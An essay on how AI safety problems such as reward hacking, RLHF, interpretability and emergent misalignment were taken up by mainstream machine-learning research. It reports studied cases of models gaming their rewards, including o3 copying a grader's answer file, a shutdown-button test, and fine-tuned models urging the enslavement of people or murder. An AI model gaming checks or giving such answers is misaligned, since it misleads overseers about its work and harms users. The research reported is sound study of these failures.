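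With a good score, researchers can cooperate without knowing or agreeing with one another. They can compare two methods that have nothing in common and detect improvements of a percentage point or less, which add up over many papers. Automatic scoring is also faster and cheaper than human judges, who disagree with one another. Researchers can improve the score without sharing the reasons of the person who devised it, which matters a great deal to a safety organisation whose reasons most researchers do not accept.

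The simplified problem still has to resemble the real one. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, drove progress for years even though few of its users cared about telling dog breeds apart. Methods that did well on it usually did well on other tasks too. A test without that property can lead to a long series of improvements that are useless elsewhere.

Building a good test may well be half the work, but it isn't the half Yudkowsky meant in his estimate, because someone can build a test without any idea of the solution. A test can also outlast the methods that people first try on it. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, made most earlier computer vision techniques obsolete, but researchers could keep using the old datasets.

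### From wireheading to a cleaning robot

Amodei and Steinhardt had a chance to follow their own advice three years after the meeting. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, addressed machine-learning researchers directly. The six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote that nobody needs to invoke superintelligent agents to discuss accidents, and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They used a fictional robot that cleans offices to introduce five problems:

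- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn which stray objects to throw away, although it can seldom ask their owners.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it brings habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

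Reward hacking is an example of how Amodei and colleagues turned a distant worry into a problem a student could work on. Theorists had written about "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of whatever computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues included this idea, and noted that an agent whose reward comes from a person might have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. But they listed it last of six causes, after more familiar ones such as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach, because bleach usually goes with cleaning, might pour it down the drain.

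"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, and suggested an experiment. An earlier theoretical paper had described a "delusion box", which an agent uses to distort its own perception so that it appears to earn a high reward. "Concrete Problems" proposed building simulated worlds where the opportunity for this arises naturally, then looking for ways of learning that still pursue the real objective. It also suggested first experiments for other problems. For side effects, an agent in a toy world would have to move a block past a different arrangement of vases each time, without being told to spare them. For scalable oversight, an agent would see its reward in only a tenth of its practice runs. Amodei had asked for just a plain description in 2013, and the paper added a first experiment, but this was still much less than an 80 per cent solution.

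A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small test environments, each a grid of a few dozen squares. In the tests for reward hacking and related failures, the agent receives a visible reward, R, while the experimenter also records a hidden score, R*, that measures what the designer wanted. A large R with a small R* means that the agent has done what the reward specified but not what the designer intended.

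Nine years later, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these environments into text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In a tomato-watering task where an agent can tamper with what it sees, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of 3.4. In a boat race, it stepped back and forth over one square to collect the same reward repeatedly instead of going round the course. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller open models directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. Two university researchers could run these experiments, but they could not have retrained a leading commercial model.

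The prompts did not say what the task was, so some of the bad scores may reflect confusion. When told to complete laps of the boat race, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Another version, which reasons at length before acting, reached 48 with no instructions. Confusion therefore explains a good part of the first version's failure, though probably not all of it.

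### A second list, and what it left out

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the earlier list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI worked on both lists. The new one has four parts: making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring them, giving them the right objectives, and using machine learning to reduce wider dangers such as cyberattacks. For each problem, the paper gives a motivation and then directions for research. Many of the motivations are accidents familiar to engineers, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

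"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) mentioned long-term risks but did not discuss at length the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In a forum post the following year, Hendrycks, the paper's first author, said that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that possibility. The post then related many of the same problems to it. For example, the paper mentions power-seeking in one sentence, as an unintended goal that researchers might try to detect, while the post treats it as a problem in its own right because misaligned systems that seek power "could permanently disempower humanity".

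The omission made the paper easier for a sceptical reader to accept. But people who take up a problem usually simplify it, and they need to know what it is for to judge whether the simplified version still matters.

### Which problems found followers

The most widely studied problems already had a following before the lists were published. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and said that distributional shift also had a sizeable literature, while reward hacking and side effects had much less. Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, was already a busy field when Hendrycks and colleagues listed it.

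*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) roughly rates how neglected each problem was. The least neglected were adversarial robustness, models' estimates of their own uncertainty, and transparency (the study of what happens inside a model). Among the most neglected were honesty, aversion to power, moral decision-making and cyberdefence. According to Hendrycks, a handful of people were working on aversion to power in 2022, and nobody was working on "value clarification" (building systems that help people find mistakes in their own moral aims).

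| Problem | Tests | Following |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gridworlds in 2017, many tests of language-model agents since 2025 | Small at first, growing fast since 2025 |
| Side effects | Gridworlds in 2017, a larger environment called SafeLife by 2020 | A small circle of safety researchers |
| Safe exploration | A benchmark for deep learning by 2020 | Sizeable before 2016 |
| Distributional shift | Many | Sizeable before 2016 |
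| Adversarial robustness | A standard test, described below | Large before 2021 |
| Aversion to power | None listed in 2021 | A handful of people in 2022 |
| Value clarification | Suggested in 2021 | Nobody in 2022 |

Scalable oversight is missing from the table because its main product was a method, RLHF, which companies adopted widely.

Suggesting a measure was not enough to attract researchers to value clarification. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed testing whether a system could score highly in the philosophy olympiad, a contest for school students, or predict how influential a philosophy paper would become, but a year later nobody had taken this up. Even a finished test might not be enough. There were several for side effects, but the follow-up work stayed within a small group. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) thanks seven people for comments, including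 Alexander Turner, who worked on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), and Carroll Wainwright, who helped build SafeLife. An agreed test is not always necessary either, since transparency drew many researchers even though the 2022 table lists it among the hardest problems to make progress on.

These judgements probably undercount work on badly defined problems. Arb Research tried to include early and obscure projects in its review of technical safety work from 2025, but admitted that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

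Many researchers took up reward hacking when language models began to cheat at real tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks such as searching a server log. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied it, which took two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to do the task honestly. The share of runs with such exploits ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A sister model of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with the same initial training but much less reinforcement learning, cheated in 0.6 per cent of runs.

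There are at least nine test sets for reward hacking by language models, all from 2025 or 2026, judging by Thaman's comparison of rival tests and the reference lists of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) and *CheatBench* (2026). Their results vary widely. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, judges found reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents. This differs from Thaman's results, probably in large part because the shortcuts were not equally tempting, so none of these numbers is a general rate of cheating.

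Some of this interest comes from inside the safety community. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests whether models cheat at programming. Gabor works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a safety organisation, and Lynch and Rosenfeld work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But researchers with no interest in safety now have a reason to care too. As Thaman points out, if a model can cheat on a test, its score no longer shows how capable it is. Amodei and colleagues had expected reward hacking to become more common as agents grew more complex. They gave later researchers a description of the problem and a line of small experiments, but researchers rushed to build tests only after reward hacking had begun to spoil other people's results.

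### Drift towards the puzzle

In January 2014, Muehlhauser described a difficulty that arises after researchers have agreed to work on a problem. According to Steinhardt and Muehlhauser's notes, he had learned from MIRI's workshops that people who simply enjoyed a logic puzzle could work all day on questions close to MIRI's and produce nothing of value to Friendly AI. The most novel progress came from people who kept asking, "How would an AI use this?" Steinhardt expected less trouble where the connection to safety was obvious, as in program synthesis, which automatically generates software from a statement of what it should do.

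Muehlhauser was generalising from a few workshops, and MIRI judged what counted as useful. Research on adversarial robustness provides a much larger case. In its standard test, an attacker takes an image x and adds a change δ, whose size must not exceed a fixed limit ε (‖δ‖ ≤ ε). The attacker wins if the system then misclassifies the image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, explains that the limit is convenient because an image changed so little still shows the same object, so researchers can reuse its original label and score the result automatically. The overview compares this test to the fruit fly in biology, good for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

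Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. Three years later, Hendrycks and colleagues found that research still largely focused on one such game, in which an attacker may change an input only slightly. They warned against relying too heavily on any one simplification, and pointed out that malware only has to get past a detector and need not look almost identical to a harmless program. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that a decade of work has brought slow progress even on this toy problem, and that the newer problems, which concern language models, are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. Researchers who move to more realistic problems therefore find it much harder to tell whether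 they are making progress.

Something similar happened with distributional shift. One popular approach detects unfamiliar inputs by checking whether a classifier has low confidence in its answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this confuses an uncertain answer with an unfamiliar input. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may have low confidence about a blurred photograph of a cat, which is a familiar kind of input, and high confidence that an aeroplane is a dog. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the confusion.

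These cases support Muehlhauser's prediction but suggest another cause. He blamed a lack of interest in the purpose of the work, yet many papers on adversarial attacks were written with security in mind, and some of their sharpest critics came from the same field. A convenient score seems to have mattered at least as much. Researchers who care about safety but need to publish are drawn to the version of a problem they can measure, just as their colleagues are. Tests designed for safety also favour what is easy to score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the benchmarks reviewed reduce safety to a pass or a fail, regardless of how severe a failure would be.

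Work on reward hacking has stayed closer to its original purpose, though not in every respect. Thaman cut cheating by 88 per cent with simple changes to the test environment, such as putting the grader's files out of reach. These changes help anyone who runs tests, but they offer little protection against what researchers originally worried about, an agent that finds routes its designers did not foresee. But Thaman also found that models which almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, which is useful to know for anyone concerned about more capable systems.

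The shutdown button has had a similar history. One of the 2017 gridworlds tests whether an agent avoids disabling a square that can switch it off. In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, the reasoning version of Qwen3 earned about the highest possible hidden score, but they found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the square and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the object up.

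## Which safety results have mainstream researchers used?

Researchers can work on a safety problem for years without producing anything that people outside safety research want to use. Five pieces of safety work have differed widely in their influence. Companies now use RLHF to build chatbots. The MMLU test became a standard measure of what language models know. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, grew into an active field, though researchers still dispute its usefulness. An experiment in which a model behaved maliciously after training on bad code led to a series of follow-up studies within months. A theorem that MIRI published in 2016 is widely admired among specialists in the theory of rational belief but has had little effect on machine learning.

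### How RLHF works

RLHF addresses a problem that Steinhardt predicted in 2013, that some goals would be too hard to write down by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. For the egg, the formula would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a score, and it isn't clear how to write one. A simple formula that only roughly describes the task could lead to reward hacking.

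The six authors, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. They linked the difficulty to "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and cited Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But they opened with an argument that any reinforcement learning researcher could accept. Reinforcement learning had succeeded in games and other tasks with a clear score, and a way to do without the score would let researchers apply it much more widely.

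With their method, people only have to recognise good behaviour, which is often easier than demonstrating it. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a simulated world, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from recordings of the agent and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
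3. Another learning algorithm adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's choices more accurately.

A formula that two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952 connects rewards to choices. If the reward model gives two clips the total rewards R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where exp is the exponential function. Equal totals give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The algorithm then minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the chance that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model gave the chosen clip 73 per cent, the penalty is 0.31, but if the person chose the other clip it is 1.31.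 Because people slip, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one judgement in ten is random, so a prediction can never exceed 95 per cent.

The reward model saves a great deal of human time because it can score all of the agent's practice, while people in the experiments gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its world. The judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task and took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. At that speed, the 700 comparisons used for each simulated robotics task take between 35 and 58 minutes. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers could not see how to write a reward by hand. On some tasks, agents trained on human judgements did better than agents trained on the task's true score, perhaps because people gave credit for partial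 progress.

The program chose the pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most, but this made the results worse in some tasks. People also had to keep comparing pairs while the agent learned, because otherwise it found and exploited weaknesses in the reward model. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that learns what makes people approve.

### From backflips to chatbots

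The procedure carries over to language with little change, because people can compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", a 2020 paper from a group at OpenAI, used it to train a model to summarise text. Summaries suited the method well because readers can usually tell a good one from a bad one, but nobody has a formula for the difference. Rifaki's *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, which a Stanford engineer last updated in April 2026, still includes that paper among the first four a newcomer should read, along with the 2017 paper and the one that came next.

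The next paper, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, applied the method to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its language model GPT-3. Hired labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The labellers then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36. A reward model learned from those pairs to predict which answers the labellers would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

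The result was a family of models called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company pays for computing every time a model answers, so it has a strong commercial reason to use a model that customers like better and that is less than a hundredth of the size. Ouyang and colleagues used the vocabulary of safety, writing that large language models "are not aligned with their users". But the faults they listed were untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers, which anyone with a product to sell would want to remove. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Its competitors soon used RLHF in their own products.

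The first people to use the method in a product included safety researchers. Christiano, Leike, Schulman, Hilton and Wainwright had all worked on safety and were among InstructGPT's authors. They worked for the company that owned GPT-3, so they could test the idea on it directly. The wider field was slower. In May 2022, Schulman wrote in a comment on Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022) that machine-learning researchers still greatly underrated the more elaborate methods of improving human supervision, even if they cared only about near-term usefulness. He blamed poor marketing, a lack of benchmarks and datasets, the need for experiments on human subjects, and the cost of computing. A company with customers, hired labellers and large computers can overcome the last three far more easily than a doctoral student can.

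Outside researchers still adopted the method. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) described learning a reward from paired comparisons as common and listed a dozen works that had done it. It also disputed the formula above, arguing that people comparing two clips may care less about the reward collected in each than about regret, roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. A model based on regret worked better. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) applied the method to robot hands, with a single reward model trained on people's comparisons across many tasks so that the hands would move more like a person's.

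Other researchers have since removed parts of the original design. In 2023, a Stanford group introduced Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *SP3O* (2026) does something similar for agents that act over many steps. It uses people's preferences to estimate how much better one segment of behaviour is than another, and adjusts the agent directly. Researchers tend to refine a method like this only when they expect to keep using it.

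Citation counts suggest that the method spread widely, but they vary greatly between indexes. One online index listed 19,484 citations for "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al.) in May 2026, while another had listed only 4,260 a month earlier. Indexes cover different publications and update at different times, so a count means little without its source and date. Rankings within one index are more reliable. "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" (Christiano et al.) ranked 15th in the March 2026 edition of Paper Digest's list of the most influential NeurIPS 2017 papers.

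### Would RLHF have happened anyway?

Academic researchers worked on learning from human judgements before safety organisations did. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of this work, and wrote that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. An older system, TAMER, dates from 2009 and also learned a reward function from human feedback. These systems handled much simpler problems, often with features that a programmer had chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues moved to simulated robots with dozens of joints and to video games, where the network had to find its own features. They also had people compare short clips instead of whole recordings, and so gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time.

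*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a forum post by a doctoral student, used TAMER and its relatives to argue that academics who never mention advanced AI do a good deal of useful safety work. It listed nine such contributions from about two decades. A commenter objected that the post also named two results by safety researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more important than any of the nine. The commenter thought that the core problems need people who are actually trying to solve them.

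Safety researchers probably brought RLHF into use some years earlier than would otherwise have happened, and influenced the form it took. Academics had the basic method first, and companies selling language models would have looked for some way to make them follow instructions anyway. But the academic version had stayed small for years. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on the method, explains that preferences became central because the alignment community, the researchers trying to give AI systems the right goals, wanted to optimise for things as complicated as human values. Whether the earlier adoption of RLHF also sped up capabilities is disputed.

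### A test that outsiders used for their own purposes

RLHF at least does something that safety researchers wanted, but a widely used result can also lose almost all connection with safety. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented the test known as MMLU. Hendrycks is also the first author of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and now directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

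"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the MMLU benchmark, aimed to find models' important shortcomings. It reported that models often did not know when they were wrong and that their accuracy on morality and law was close to chance, and both findings bear on safety. But companies wanted a single number to show how much a new model knew, so they reported an average that did not show how the model did on the morality questions. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023, and that December Google announced that Gemini Ultra had reached 90 per cent and passed human experts. Citations capture only part of this use, because companies put such scores in launch announcements that many indexes do not cover.

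MMLU is easy to adopt. Anyone with access to a model can download the questions, get a score within hours, and compare it with everyone else's. Developers can use it to check and advertise their progress without having any opinion about the dangers of AI. As the best models approached full marks, developers turned to harder tests and used them in the same way.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as influence by people worried about the long term. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) catalogued research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly, and excluded papers that somebody would probably have written without such worries. In a discussion of the database, Riedel called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline", because similar work would probably exist even if nobody did research for the sake of transformative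 AI safety, but allowed that this might be wrong. Riedel's judgment seems right for MMLU, since language models were improving quickly in 2020, their developers had outgrown the earlier tests, and someone would have made a broader one. The test may have led researchers to take its authors' other work more seriously, though that would be hard to measure.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability has drawn many researchers, but mostly as a subject to study and much less as a tool. Its aim is to reverse-engineer the computation a trained network carries out. Chris Olah, the second author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led much of the early work at Google, then at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, which he co-founded. The work is relevant to safety because a deceptive model could behave well whenever people test it. Its behaviour alone therefore cannot show what it is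 aiming at, but examining its internal workings might.

One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each word it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer catalogue. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name, such as a place or a tone of voice. Much of this work needs only an open model and modest computing power, and a single striking feature can make a good figure in a paper.

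The field attracts people and money regardless of whether its tools work, and an academic who chooses it can gain students and grants within the year. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in safety research with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that language researchers had noticed an influx of eager trainees in mechanistic interpretability. Naomi Saphra of Harvard and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for supervisors had pushed some language-processing academics towards the subject. They explained, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

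Language researchers also complained that the newcomers "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream conferences and journals, and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. The charge is plausible, since years before the recent influx, language researchers were training small classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal states to find out what information they contained. According to Krueger, safety researchers outside universities say they stay away from the usual publications because they already work with everyone they want to talk to, do not know how to write machine-learning papers, and are too busy. If those are the reasons, one would expect reinvention, and some of the apparent influence of safety research on language processing is older work under a new name.

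Some of the strongest criticism came from within safety research. Hendrycks called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Google DeepMind, which had one of the largest teams, pulled back from part of its mechanistic interpretability work in 2025. Earlier that year, the team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. It stayed in the field but turned to methods it could judge by whether they helped with a practical task.

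Mechanistic interpretability is a whole field, so no single citation count can measure its influence. Its growth shows that safety researchers can help make a topic fashionable. Practical use is harder to find, although one example comes from efforts to explain a strange safety result from 2025.

### Bad code and bad character

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported an unintended effect of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They presented the work at ICML, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. Several authors belonged to safety organisations, including Truthful AI in Berkeley and the Center on Long-Term Risk in London. Others worked at universities or at the British government's AI Security Institute.

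Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. It also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it might answer that machines should enslave people. When a user complained about her husband, it might suggest hiring a killer. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 per cent.

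The control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Willingness to obey harmful requests was not enough either, because models trained to stop refusing them did not become malicious in general. The most informative control used the same insecure answers but changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, for example to use in teaching. Those models did not become malicious either. Since the code was identical, the difference had to come from its context, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the training examples seem to imply makes the difference. An assistant that adds security holes to a stranger's program without warning is acting maliciously, and a model trained on such examples may learn to be malicious in general as well as to write insecure code.

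The 20 per cent figure comes from questions the researchers selected, and the answer format also affects the rate. The rates rose when the researchers asked for answers formatted like code, which resembled the training examples. In one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, the rate on the ordinary questions stayed below 10 per cent. The effect appears in several models, but the rate in one experiment does not predict the rate in another.

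Other researchers produced follow-ups within months. Some found that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports had the same effect, with malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Others got it by training models on examples of reward hacking. Betley and colleagues also produced it by training on sequences of numbers alone. They had collected the sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and these often included numbers such as 666.

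The computing power needed to join in also fell quickly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reproduced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in the earlier open example. A student can run experiments on a model of that size with a single graphics card. Their models also gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent, which makes it easier to tell malicious answers from nonsense. The two lead authors were MATS fellows who worked with researchers from Google DeepMind.

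Later papers tried to explain emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposed that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion cannot fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues later found it in a base model, which had not had any safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found features inside the affected models that correspond to kinds of character. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly and could predict which models would show it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. An interpretability method thus helped with a practical problem, and a company used a result that had come mostly from non-profits and universities.

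Companies often fine-tune models and sell the service to customers, so they need to know whether a faulty dataset could spoil a model's general behaviour. The result was also surprising, since experts surveyed before the first paper appeared did not expect anything like it. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, a survey of the field in 2025, says the new agenda "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". Many of the follow-ups came from safety researchers or company safety teams, so the result has spread fast among people already close to the subject. There is less evidence that it has changed mainstream research.

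### A theorem with nothing to run

Almost anyone could help investigate the puzzle of emergent misalignment. "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI completed in 2016, solved a deep problem but left very little for machine-learning researchers to do. The problem is how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check, such as the claim that a particular digit of π, far beyond any that a computer has reached, is a 7. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every logical conclusion, so the probability must be 0 or 1. A reasoner with limited time would do better to assign a probability of 10 per cent.

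MIRI cared about this because an AI that rewrites its own code has to predict what programs will do before running them. The question is closely related to the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and a colleague had failed to overcome.

The paper's answer uses an imaginary market. Every mathematical claim has a price between 0 and 1 dollar, which represents how strongly the reasoner currently believes it, and a share pays a dollar if the claim is true. Each day a theorem prover adds more proven claims to a list, and the market sets new prices. The traders are all the computer programs that can compute their trades reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without bound. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

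This condition has many consequences. Suppose the market kept pricing each claim that a successive distant digit of π is a 7 at 30 cents. A trader could keep selling those shares, pay out on about a tenth of them, and make unlimited profits. The condition rules this out, so a logical inductor's prices must settle near 10 cents, as long as no fast program can find a pattern in the digits. By similar arguments, Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the prices converge, that they obey the laws of probability in the limit, and that they reflect patterns among true claims well before those claims are proved. The reasoner also comes to trust its own future beliefs, in a precise sense.

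"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor exists by describing an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget and adds their orders together. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. But the search takes too long for the algorithm to be used on real problems, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that might take.

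The result found readers in a field neighbouring machine learning. A shorter version appeared in 2017 at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Six years later, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, two of whom worked at a university, drew on it for a theory of how agents with limited computing power should make decisions. The theorem doesn't give people who train neural networks code, a dataset or better scores.

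Yudkowsky had thought he must solve 80 per cent of a problem before others would take it up, and MIRI went well past that. The remaining work was to make the method fast enough to run, which might take a decade or prove impossible. A mostly solved problem is therefore less attractive than it sounds, unless a student can finish the rest as a project.

### Counting by organisation

Counting citations for whole organisations would avoid picking out famous cases, but the totals are hard to interpret. In one of the most careful attempts, Riedel and Deibel covered 17 organisations with at least some focus on transformative AI. They tried to include every formal research paper these organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 papers, and divided each paper's citations equally among the organisations that worked on it. DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the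 Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford contributed the most technical work.

Riedel and Deibel themselves called the drawbacks of such counting "massive". Citations at best measure how much discussion a paper has caused. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those on self-driving cars, have a wider audience and can dominate a ranking. The rule excluding work that was likely to exist anyway also removed many papers that mainstream researchers were most likely to use. That rule suits donors who want to know what an organisation adds, but it makes the database a poor measure of uptake. The 2020 count was probably incomplete too, since it had 50 technical papers from the safety organisations, down from 73 in 2019, and the compilers could not explain the fall.

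More recent totals are larger. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, an average of about 49 per paper. At least 37 of the papers had 37 citations or more. By the higher of the two indexes' counts, the InstructGPT paper alone has over two and a half times as many citations as all of these papers together. MATS cannot take full credit for its total, because fellows work with mentors at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a mentor may have supplied the idea for a paper. This joint work makes it harder to separate a safety organisation from the mainstream it wants to influence.

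*The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, an observatory at Georgetown University, found that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. ETO defines safety broadly, so its figure includes much work that has little to do with advanced AI. A few heavily cited papers can also raise an average considerably. These figures don't separate citations by other safety researchers from citations by outsiders, and only citations by outsiders are evidence of mainstream uptake.

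### What the used results have in common

The cases differ most in what another researcher needs in order to begin, and in what that researcher gets out of it soon.

| Result | What someone needs to begin | What they gain soon |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A trained model, paid judges, a good deal of computing | A model that people prefer to use |
| MMLU | A file of questions and access to a model | A score to compare and publish |
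| Mechanistic interpretability | An open model and modest computing | Papers, students and grants |
| Emergent misalignment | A few thousand examples and a small open model | A puzzle to explain, safer fine-tuning |
| "Logical Induction" | A strong background in logic | Nothing in ordinary machine learning |

Each of the first four benefits researchers whether or not they believe the safety argument. Three of them are also cheap to start on and can produce a paper in well under a year. In the 2022 discussion of Ruthenis's post, an anonymous commenter wrote that a graduate student ideally wants a topic that can go "from zero to paper in less than a year", with several chances for further work, and did not think AI safety had one. Emergent misalignment fits that description almost exactly. RLHF did not, because it was expensive and needed human judges, but its inventors worked for companies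 that could afford it and stood to profit from the result.

A safety result needs to be useful to the people adopting it as well as easy to start using. The tests for side effects described earlier came with working code, but few researchers used them, probably because companies weren't losing customers over such side effects. Results that are useful to companies also vary in how much of their original purpose they keep. Companies that adopted RLHF gained a method for giving models goals that are hard to write down, while those that adopted MMLU gained a way to compare models' scores.

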